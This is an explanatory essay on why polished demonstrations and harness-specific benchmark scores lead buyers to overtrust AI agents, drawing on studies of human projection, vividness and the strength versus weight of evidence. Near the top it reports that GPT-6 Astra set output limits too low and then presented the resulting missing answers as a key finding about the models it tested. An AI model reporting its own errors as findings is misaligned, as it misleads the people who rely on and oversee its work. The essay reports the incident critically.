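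Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They warn that the other 35% may be the harder part, and write that every one of the tasks "would be rejected or revised if a human had submitted it."

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An audience watching it design and run the experiment and write up a striking result would have been impressed, and only someone who checked the setup would have known that the result was an error.

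Epoch published a second round in November. Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in it met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from benchmarks. A buyer who relied on the index would have missed this gap.

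Epoch set a demanding standard for its own kind of work. A company that wants first drafts for an employee to correct could be very happy with output that meets 82% of Epoch's requirements. But an organization considering a rollout without review needs output that is acceptable as delivered, and on these tasks it was not.

### One model, two scores

In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the organization behind the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

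The setups differ in what information the model retains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that in the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so it can keep using them.

The previous version of the model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum reasoning effort, in a run that cost about $26,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With the adapter, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7% with the adapter when testers set its reasoning effort to none.

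OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the higher score. In July it showed that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and its software for developers offers both settings. With them on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But a customer whose own software discards the model's reasoning between steps should expect performance closer to the lower score.

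Comparing scores from different setups can mislead people. Many reports set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard setup. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison without the caveat. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also looks far better than the 79% that Mowshowitz (2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, but Fable's score came from the standard setup, where Astra scored 70.3%.

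### The objection from rapid progress

An optimistic director could accept all of this and still want to buy. Even if the agent is unreliable today, the director might expect AI to improve so quickly that the agent will be as good as the demonstration suggested by the time the contract is signed and the staff are trained.

Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. Eight months later, they had reached 79% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

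AI agents have also improved at paid work, though from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of 240 freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI agent's work as at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the gap between the two results at eight months. Scores on Epoch's tests rose even faster, if its two rounds are comparable, from 65% of requirements met by Claude Fable 5.1 in October to 82% by Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch has also dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that work.

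Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but they argue that capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy, which agents rarely reach on realistic tasks. Even a perfect score applies only to the test that produced it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 65% on Epoch's tasks in the same month.

A model's success in a demonstration may not carry over to a harder version of the same task. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the highest difficulty, Astra won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. An honest demonstration at the basic difficulty would have been nearly flawless, but it would have given a very poor idea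 of how Astra performs at the highest.

Optimists are often right that a system will soon be capable of the work, but an organization that treats it as already dependable will suffer from its failures in the meantime.

Suppose the support agent fails 20% of the time at launch and its failure rate halves every four months. If it handles 10,000 requests a month, and each success saves $6 while each uncaught error costs $54, the company loses about $137,000 in the first four months. In the fifth month the failure rate reaches 10% and the agent breaks even for the month. The company finishes the year about $60,000 ahead. The director who wanted to buy would feel vindicated, even though waiting four months to switch the agent on would have left the company about $197,000 ahead at the end of the same year and spared its customers more than 6,000 errors.

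The rate of improvement in this example is an assumption. If the agent did not improve at all, the early launch would lose $720,000 over the year. There can also be good reasons to start early with a person checking the output, since employees learn to use the system and the company collects evidence about it. Progress is a much better argument for starting this way than for starting without a reviewer.

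### The march of nines

In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy explained why it can take a long time to get from a demonstration to a dependable system. He called the work a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. The second nine is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and in his experience "every single nine is the same amount of work."

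Explaining why self-driving cars had taken so long, Karpathy traced their demonstrations back to a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need between three and five years to reach 99.9%. These figures come from memory and from one company, so they are only a rule of thumb.

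Karpathy did not apply the rule to everything. The gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures do serious harm, and he included software that holds people's personal data in that category, but not casual programming. Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which current models already have. Karpathy doubted that the models have as much of either as people think, but he agreed that software should spread much faster than anything that has to move through the physical world.

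Karpathy's experience soon supported the optimists. In the October interview, he said agents could not yet do an employee's job because "they just don't work." In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him as saying that after the latest models arrived that December, their code kept coming out fine and he could not remember when he had last corrected it. Weeks of successes on one's own work are far better evidence than a demonstration, because nobody selected them. That evidence is weaker if the user checks less as trust grows, and Karpathy said he "trusted the system more and more."

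Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much testing to confirm as the one before, though it may take the same amount of work to build. The last column of the table is calculated with the 95% bound from earlier.

| Success rate | Failures per 10,000 requests | Clean trials needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 99% | 100 | 299 |
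| 99.9% | 10 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 29,956 |

A vendor could therefore improve its agent's success rate from 90% to 99.9% between two board meetings, preventing 990 errors in every 10,000 requests, without the directors seeing any difference in the demonstrations. If each demonstration consisted of three requests, both would probably go well, since even the 90% agent gets through three in a row 73% of the time.

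## How people infer general ability from a few successes

Suppose the vendor also gives the agent a harder request. A customer abroad has returned half of a gift order, paid for partly with a voucher, and wants to know what happens to the customs charge. The agent works out the right refund and explains it clearly. The directors conclude that it must also be able to handle simpler requests, such as changing an address.

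Inferring general ability from a few successes is reasonable with a new employee. Someone who can resolve a complicated foreign refund has almost always learned to handle the simple cases too, and will usually notice when something has gone wrong. Schools and employers rely on this when they judge a candidate from a short test.

An AI system can answer a hard question without the skills a person would need to answer it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack some of the processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own work, and that people's intuitions about how AI behavior generalizes across tasks are therefore badly wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example that a person who can define "metaphor" can normally tell whether a text contains one. But language models frequently do well on one test of a concept and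 poorly on another that people would find easy. Mancoridis and colleagues called this "potemkin understanding" in 2025.

Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged." *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people cannot tell where its error rate is high. GPT-6.2 Astra's very different results on ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch's tasks showed that current models are still uneven.

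### A model of human projection

Human projection is the assumption that tasks that are hard or easy for people are also hard or easy for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) models this assumption mathematically, starting from how people judge one another.

In one model, a person has a single level of ability, θ, in a field such as mathematics, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Designers of standardized tests use similar models to score students.

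Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a new employee is able. An able employee resolves 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and a less able one resolves 90% and 20%. The table shows how likely the manager should think it is that the employee is able after seeing one case.

| What the manager sees | Probability if able | Probability if less able | Chance that the employee is able |
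|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy case | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Success on a hard case | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Failure on an easy case | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Failure on a hard case | 40% | 80% | 33% |

So far the manager has made no mistake. The mistake comes from using human difficulty to judge an AI:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The number λ (lambda) measures how much someone projects human difficulty onto the AI. At 0, they judge correctly how hard tasks are for the AI, and at 1 they assume that tasks are as hard for the AI as for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by supposing that people start from how hard a task is for humans and adjust that estimate using noisy evidence about the AI. The noisier the evidence, the closer λ is to 1, so a director who has never used the agent should project more than an employee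 who works with it every day.

If the directors judge the agent as the manager judges the employee, they will expect it to resolve 96% of easy cases after seeing it succeed on the hard refund (0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 90%). If it actually resolves only 80% of easy cases, however well it does on hard ones, the directors are overconfident by 16 points. But they would have expected 94% before seeing the hard refund, so the demonstration added only two of those points. Its main effect was to persuade them that the agent was capable enough to deploy.

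### Predicting ChatGPT's answers in mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

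The researchers asked 911 people to estimate the percentage chance that ChatGPT had answered each problem correctly, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants first attempted each problem themselves, and they earned more for accurate predictions.

On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of getting a problem right, which was almost exactly correct. However, they expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, when it actually got around 80% of both right. A company that accurately estimates an AI agent's average performance could make the same mistake by letting it do easy work unsupervised and keeping the hard work for people.

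As problems got harder, participants' expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. Participants may have thought machines were better at mathematics in general, which fits the data better than the alternative that they only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. The most optimistic tenth of participants judging a person had expectations that fell almost exactly as steeply as those of participants judging ChatGPT.

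In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different one, and revised their estimate. Successes on hard problems raised estimates more than successes on easy ones, and the researchers' figures imply a difference of about 13 percentage points between the easiest and hardest successes shown. Failures lowered estimates more when the problem was easy, but the difference was only about five points. In an interview published by MIT IDE in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said that people overreact to "both hard successes and easy mistakes."

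This part of the experiment did not test the directors' inference directly, because participants revised estimates only for hard problems. The researchers avoided easy problems because expectations for those were already close to 100%. They also suggest that people may react more strongly to hard successes simply because they think a hard problem has more in common with other hard problems than an easy one does. The evidence that people expect AI to do well on easy tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that a success on a hard task raises that expectation.

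### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux then asked what happens when a company sees many results and can change its mind. In their model, a company can give an easy task and a hard task each to people or to AI. It knows how able its people are but has to learn about the AI from the tasks the AI is given. The researchers look for an equilibrium, in which the company's decision makes sense given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the ones that best fit the results of that decision.

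Suppose people succeed on 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeds on 66% of both. The best policy is to give the AI only the hard tasks. But a company cannot settle on this policy if it assumes that whatever is easy or hard for people is equally so for the AI. It sees the AI beat people by a wide margin on hard tasks, infers that the AI is more capable and so must be better at easy tasks too, and gives it both kinds.

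The company now sees the AI fail a third of the easy tasks, but this doesn't correct its mistake because it still tries to explain all the results with a single level of ability. The best fit using the logistic curve common in test design implies that the AI succeeds on about 90% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones. Both estimates are badly wrong, but they are higher than people's success rates, so the company keeps assigning every task to the AI.

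A company that projects the AI's results on one task onto another ends up giving it all of the work or none, unless the AI and people are exactly tied. Giving it none is always an equilibrium, because a company that never uses the AI never sees results that could change its mind. Outside a tie, splitting the work is never an equilibrium, because any result that makes the AI look better or worse than people on one task has the same effect on how it looks on the other.

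### Morgan and the black box

The researchers tested this prediction with the same success rates. Participants saw 30 easy problems and 30 hard ones. They gave each problem to either a person or an AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they chose who would handle ten more problems of each type.

Half of the participants saw a human-like AI named Morgan, whose answers to sample questions appeared as if someone were typing them. The instructions described Morgan in the active voice. The other half saw a "black box" with no name or human features. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like presentation to encourage people to judge the AI as they would a person.

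In the final choice, 34% of people who saw Morgan gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, and 55% of people who saw Morgan chose this, compared with 73% of those who saw the black box.

These figures come from a small sample of 59 people in one group and 58 in the other. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less full adoption with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. The researchers think many of those participants misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. That explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the first results. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect on full adoption than for the effect on good decisions.

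Even with Morgan, most participants split the work, which someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the AI would not do. Giving everything to the AI was also only a small mistake. It would get an average of 13.2 of the last 20 problems right, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for giving everything to people. In a real company, it could do much more harm, because customers may be especially angry about a mistake on something simple.

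Vendors often present AI systems much as the researchers presented Morgan. If the board's customer-support agent had a first name and a friendly voice, the directors might be more inclined to treat it as a colleague who could do the whole job.

### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how likely people think a model is to answer one question correctly, given how it answered another. They call the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function. Their study covered 79 tasks, from law and moral philosophy to tracking the positions of football players.

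The researchers collected 18,972 judgments. For each one, a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw the model's answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimates. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, should not affect anyone's view of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds and asked about those more often.

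People decide where to use a model based on what they infer about its abilities. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among them, it will get a third wrong. The user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

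To measure this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For a single question the score is:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is a person's belief that it will answer correctly. The person gains by trusting right answers and doubting wrong ones, and α (alpha) is how much the wrong ones matter relative to the right ones. This person should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). The company in the earlier example saves $6 on each success and loses $54 on each uncaught error, so its α is 9 and its threshold is 90%.

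The researchers scored eight models from 2023 or earlier. The table shows three of them, including those that ranked first and last.

| α | Threshold for using the model | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked best at a 50% threshold and worst at 99%. At the higher threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model's wrong answers. They doubted GPT-4's wrong answers slightly less than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

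The reversal is small. The gap between first and last place at 99% is only 0.013, and the researchers estimated each score from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could account for some of it. They also used BERT, a language model trained on the survey, to predict what people would believe about each pair. The score is based on degrees of belief, not on actual decisions to use a model. GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at the 90% threshold, which is already demanding for many businesses.

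Nobody appears to have repeated the test with models from 2025 or 2026, so the ranking covers only older models. Newer models make far fewer simple mistakes, which could bring their performance closer to what people expect, but their remaining failures could be harder to foresee.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper, models a worker who divides limited time among projects with help from an AI system. If the worker judges the system's ability correctly, a larger system increases total output. If the worker overestimates it, they may cut their own effort so much that, over some range of sizes, a larger system reduces total output. If they underestimate it, output still rises with the system's size, but more slowly. The paper shows that a better system could leave a company worse off, but not how often this happens.

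### One machine, one ability

People seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's, even though human projection might lead them to treat the two alike. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners.

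Participants who received no feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner by only 0.8. They also expected skill at one topic to carry over to the others much more for an AI than for a person. This difference persisted among participants who saw their partner's real score after every set. When an AI partner did worse overall than these participants had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two where they had been underestimating it.

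Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Participants did learn that their AI partner was stronger on some topics than others, but they didn't separate the topics enough. The experiment took place in January 2023, and people who have since used AI for several years may show less of this bias.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) suggests that at least part of the habit persists. In the experiment, 240 people worked with one simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, for a total of 7,200 trials. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and gave a new estimate of the assistant's accuracy.

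Some of the participants' confidence carried over when they moved to a new task. Each additional 10 points of confidence at the end of one task predicted 3 to 4 more points at the start of the next. A director who leaves a demonstration of letter writing with 95% confidence would therefore start out about 9 to 12 points more confident in the same system's handling of refunds than a director who leaves with 65%, before either has seen it handle any.

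The researchers treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Someone who has watched an assistant do well has some reason to think its makers are competent, and can sensibly carry a little of that confidence over to a new task. In this experiment, though, the researchers had fixed the three accuracy rates in advance, so the confidence participants carried over was a poor guide to the next task.

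### Evidence that people distrust AI after errors

Much of the research on how people respond to algorithms suggests that they trust them too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published a paper on "algorithm aversion," the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues summarize this work as showing that a few visible errors can reduce trust more than Bayes' rule would justify, and that people then rely less even on algorithms that are better than the alternative.

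Vafa and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Their BERT model predicted that people would change their minds about a second question 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer to the first, but 32% after seeing a right one.

Projection can produce this kind of distrust by itself. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions using advice checked by people. Its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

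The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half of the participants saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw stranger ones. The drop in confidence was 80% larger after the strange mistakes. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose Dewey, against 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (roughly 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (roughly 15) went on to use it, so the result for actual use is fragile. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the participants who gave up on it may have lost a useful service because its errors looked stupid.

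The same researchers extended their adoption model to a technology that improves over time. In the model, a company that assumes tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI starts with too little confidence. It adopts AI later than it should because it takes failures on easy tasks as a sign that the AI cannot do hard ones either. Once the AI seems abler than people overall, the company becomes overconfident and gives it every task, including those that people still do better.

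Biswas and colleagues found that, within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Such small revisions are hard to reconcile with a sharp loss of trust after one error. But the participants gave a numerical estimate after every trial, and someone deciding whether to keep using an algorithm may react differently.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) casts doubt on whether easy mistakes are especially damaging. The experiment tested whether people would use a tool less if it failed on easy tasks than if it failed on hard ones, and found no significant difference. A follow-up analysis found that any such effect was concentrated among participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI. The researchers had not planned that analysis as a main test, so the result is tentative,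 but it fits the idea that people project less as they learn where AI tends to fail. If so, projection may be fading among engineers but still common among executives.

### When a demonstration hides the failures

The evidence for algorithm aversion comes from people who saw algorithms make errors. A presenter can arrange a demonstration so that the audience sees none. The same tendency to judge a system by its visible errors could then make the audience overconfident in it.

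Suppose each success raises a director's estimate of an AI agent's reliability by two points and each failure lowers it by eight. If the director watches the agent succeed at eight ordinary requests and fail at two, the estimate doesn't change. If the presenter shows only the eight successes, the estimate rises by 16 points. Hiding failures therefore helps a presenter more when people react to failures more strongly.

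A presenter who wants to impress will pick tasks that people find hard, and success on these tasks influenced participants most in the mathematics experiment. The audience will probably not ask to see easy tasks, such as changing an address, because they seem too trivial for a board meeting.

Updating slowly only partly protects people from overconfidence when they don't know that failed attempts were hidden. In the earlier example, ten successes without retries should raise the directors' belief that they have the stronger agent from 30% to 93%. Directors who update half as much would reach about 62%. But if the vendor made up to five private attempts at each request and showed the best one, the belief should have stayed close to 30%, so even cautious directors who don't know about the retries would be far too confident.

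This account of demonstrations is an inference, since none of these experiments tested a sales demonstration. Most participants were recruited online and paid a few dollars. Directors have more at stake, can ask questions and know that the vendor wants to sell them something, so they may discount what they see. Participants also received honest feedback, so the experiments did not test how people reason when someone else has chosen the evidence.

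A better method is to compare what a job requires with what the system can do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) recommends measuring the underlying capabilities that tasks demand, much as knowing that an athlete can jump at most two meters lets us predict failure at three. A board can apply a crude version of this by asking to see the agent do the dullest and most common parts of the job.

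If the directors skip that step, their confidence may not last. Suppose that in its first week, the agent sends a parcel to a customer's old address. The directors saw no failures in the demonstration, and now the agent has failed at something any new employee could do. They might withdraw it from every task, including the foreign refunds it handles better than their staff.

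## Vivid examples, statistics and first impressions

The directors would probably have been less impressed if the vendor had brought a page of test results to the board meeting instead of a working agent. Experiments on vividness give only modest support to the common explanation that a demonstration is more vivid than a page of figures.

### Does vividness persuade?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave the most widely used definition of vividness. Information is vivid if it holds attention and excites the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close in time, in space or to the senses. A refund that appears on the screen while the directors watch is vivid by this definition, whereas the statistic "The agent resolved 264 of 300 requests" is not.

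In theory, vividness inflates confidence through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A director who can still picture the agent sorting out the foreign refund would overestimate how often it gets such requests right.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all." Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote this conclusion in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* and describe later work that may explain why people still believe in the effect. In two experiments that Taylor and Thompson published with colleagues in 1988, participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but these messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, note that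 vividness often has no effect and can make a message less convincing.

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages moved attitudes by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who received the vivid message had a more favorable attitude than about 62% of those who received the dull one, where 50% would mean no effect. When they removed the most extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes (about 57%) and 0.22 for intentions (about 59%).

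The results also varied widely, with effects on attitudes ranging from −0.46 to 1.82. Product demonstrations may be towards the upper end. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. It also had a larger effect in experiments whose participants remembered more of the message, though only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions measured memory.

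Memory could make vividness matter more after the meeting than during it. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, report that stories come to mind more easily than statistics. If the directors saw both a demonstration and a table of results, and voted a month later, they might remember the refund and forget the table. However, in one experiment that Blondé and Girandola describe, photographs made arguments easier to recall, but that did not explain why the photographs also changed people's judgments.

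Vividness probably makes a demonstration a little more persuasive, but an effect of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations is too small to explain why a board would ignore a good test report.

### Anecdotes against statistics

A demonstration also shows individual cases, whereas a test report summarizes many. Psychologists have studied this difference by comparing anecdotal evidence, which describes a specific instance, with statistical evidence, which summarizes a series of instances numerically. A demonstration is close to an anecdote, except that the audience sees the event happen.

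In a meta-analysis of 15 investigations, Allen and colleagues found that statistical evidence was slightly more persuasive than narrative evidence, with a correlation of 0.101. That is equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations, similar in size to the vividness effect when outliers are excluded.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 61 papers and found that whether anecdotes or statistics had more influence depended on how emotionally engaged people were. Anecdotes had more influence when the issue involved a severe threat, people's health or the participants themselves. The reverse was true for mild threats, issues unrelated to health and issues that affected someone else.

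Two other experiments fit this pattern. In the 2021 paper *When and why do people act on flawed science*, researchers gave people evidence about classroom interventions, such as tidying the room, with or without an anecdote. Average willingness to adopt the intervention was 3.62 with the anecdote and 3.60 without it. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, a 2024 paper on vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches, reached the opposite conclusion.

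How much people rely on anecdotes seems to depend on whether a decision is merely important to them or also makes them feel vulnerable. In *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), 293 people chose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favored one policy and a colleague's experience favored the other. Participants relied less on the colleague's story when the researchers made them care more about the choice without making them feel more vulnerable, but relied on it more when the researchers made them feel more vulnerable.

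A board choosing software to answer questions about parcels will therefore probably give more weight to the test figures than to a demonstration, and more so the bigger the contract. But a director who fears that competitors with better AI are about to put the company out of business may give more weight to one impressive demonstration, just when a mistake would be expensive. These predictions are extrapolations, since none of the experiments involved boards or AI.

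### Strength and weight of evidence

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered a better supported explanation in 1992, and it does not require the evidence to be vivid. They separated the strength of evidence (how extreme or striking it is) from its weight (how much of it there is or how far one can trust it). Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where the warmth of the letter is its strength and the credibility of the writer is its weight.

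People focus too much on how striking evidence is (its strength) and too little on how much of it there is (its weight). This makes them overconfident when evidence is striking but scarce, like a glowing letter from someone who barely knows the candidate, and underconfident when it is plentiful but unremarkable.

In one of Griffin and Tversky's problems, a spun coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which side. How likely is it that the coin favors heads if five spins produce five heads, and how likely is it if 17 spins produce 11 heads and six tails?

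The right answer is the same for five heads out of five as for 11 out of 17. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. That surplus is five in both cases, which gives odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) reports that Griffin and Tversky's participants put the probability at 92.5% in the first case and 64.5% in the second.

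The participants were 4.5 points overconfident about the small, striking sample but 23.5 points underconfident about the larger one. If boards behave similarly, a demonstration may persuade directors more than a test report does mainly because they undervalue the report.

Griffin and Tversky also estimated how much each component influenced people. Under Bayes' rule, doubling the number of spins while keeping the same proportion of heads should double the logarithm of the odds, and so should doubling the strength of the evidence. In their data, doubling the number of spins raised the logarithm by only about 24% (a factor of 2^0.31), while doubling the strength raised it by about 75% (a factor of 2^0.81).

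The customer-support agent can replace the coin. Suppose it resolves either 90% or 80% of requests, and the directors think the two rates are equally likely. Suppose also that each request in the demonstration is drawn at random from the real work. This assumption makes the demonstration better evidence than it really is, because presenters choose their inputs.

| Evidence | Share resolved | Probability that this is the 90% agent |
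|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: 5 of 5 requests | 100% | 64% |
| Test: 264 of 300 requests | 88% | 99.8% |
| Test: 252 of 300 requests | 84% | 3% |

A director who responds mainly to strength will find the demonstration's 100% more impressive than the test's 88%, although the test result is far better evidence. The same director may see little difference between test scores of 88% and 84%, even though that difference nearly settles which agent the company would be getting. The test would be as weak a piece of evidence as the demonstration only if the score were about 257 out of 300.

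An honest vendor could also lose the contract because of this bias. If one vendor reports 264 successes in 300 cases and another shows five requests handled perfectly, the board may choose the second vendor, even though it knows almost nothing about that vendor's product.

Antoniou and colleagues tested whether the bias persists when people have money at stake. They hid a cup of ten-sided dice from 111 people in Durham, England. The dice all had either six white sides and four blue ones or the reverse, which gave the same odds as the coin. The researchers rolled the dice in front of the participants, who then bet on which kind the cup held.

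People still gave more weight to five out of five than to 11 out of 17, but the gap averaged 6.1 percentage points across three sets of problems, compared with 20.6 in the original study. After allowing for participants' dislike of risky bets, the researchers estimated that they believed the probability was 70% after five out of five and 63% after 11 out of 17. Both should have been 88%, so participants weren't overconfident. Those who studied quantitative subjects showed less of the bias but still had some.

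The paid experiment is serious evidence against the simple claim that a few successes sharply raise confidence. It supports the narrower claim that people give a small, striking sample too much weight relative to a large, unremarkable one. However, nobody hid any rolls in the experiment, whereas a presenter can hide failed attempts.

Strength and weight also explain errors that vividness cannot, such as those in the coin problem. The participants read about hypothetical spins, and five heads in a row are no more vivid than 11 out of 17. A vendor's dull spreadsheet showing five successes out of five could therefore mislead a board in much the same way as a live demonstration. Likewise, adding videos to a report on 300 cases would not fix the problem if the directors still didn't appreciate how much more informative 300 cases are than five.

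None of these experiments compared people who watched an AI demonstration with people who read the same system's test results. The evidence that demonstrations sway buyers more than aggregate figures is therefore indirect, and comes from studies of coins, dice, insurance policies and medical treatments. A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show some managers an AI agent resolving three requests, give others its results on 300, give a third group both, and ask everyone how many of the next 100 it would resolve.

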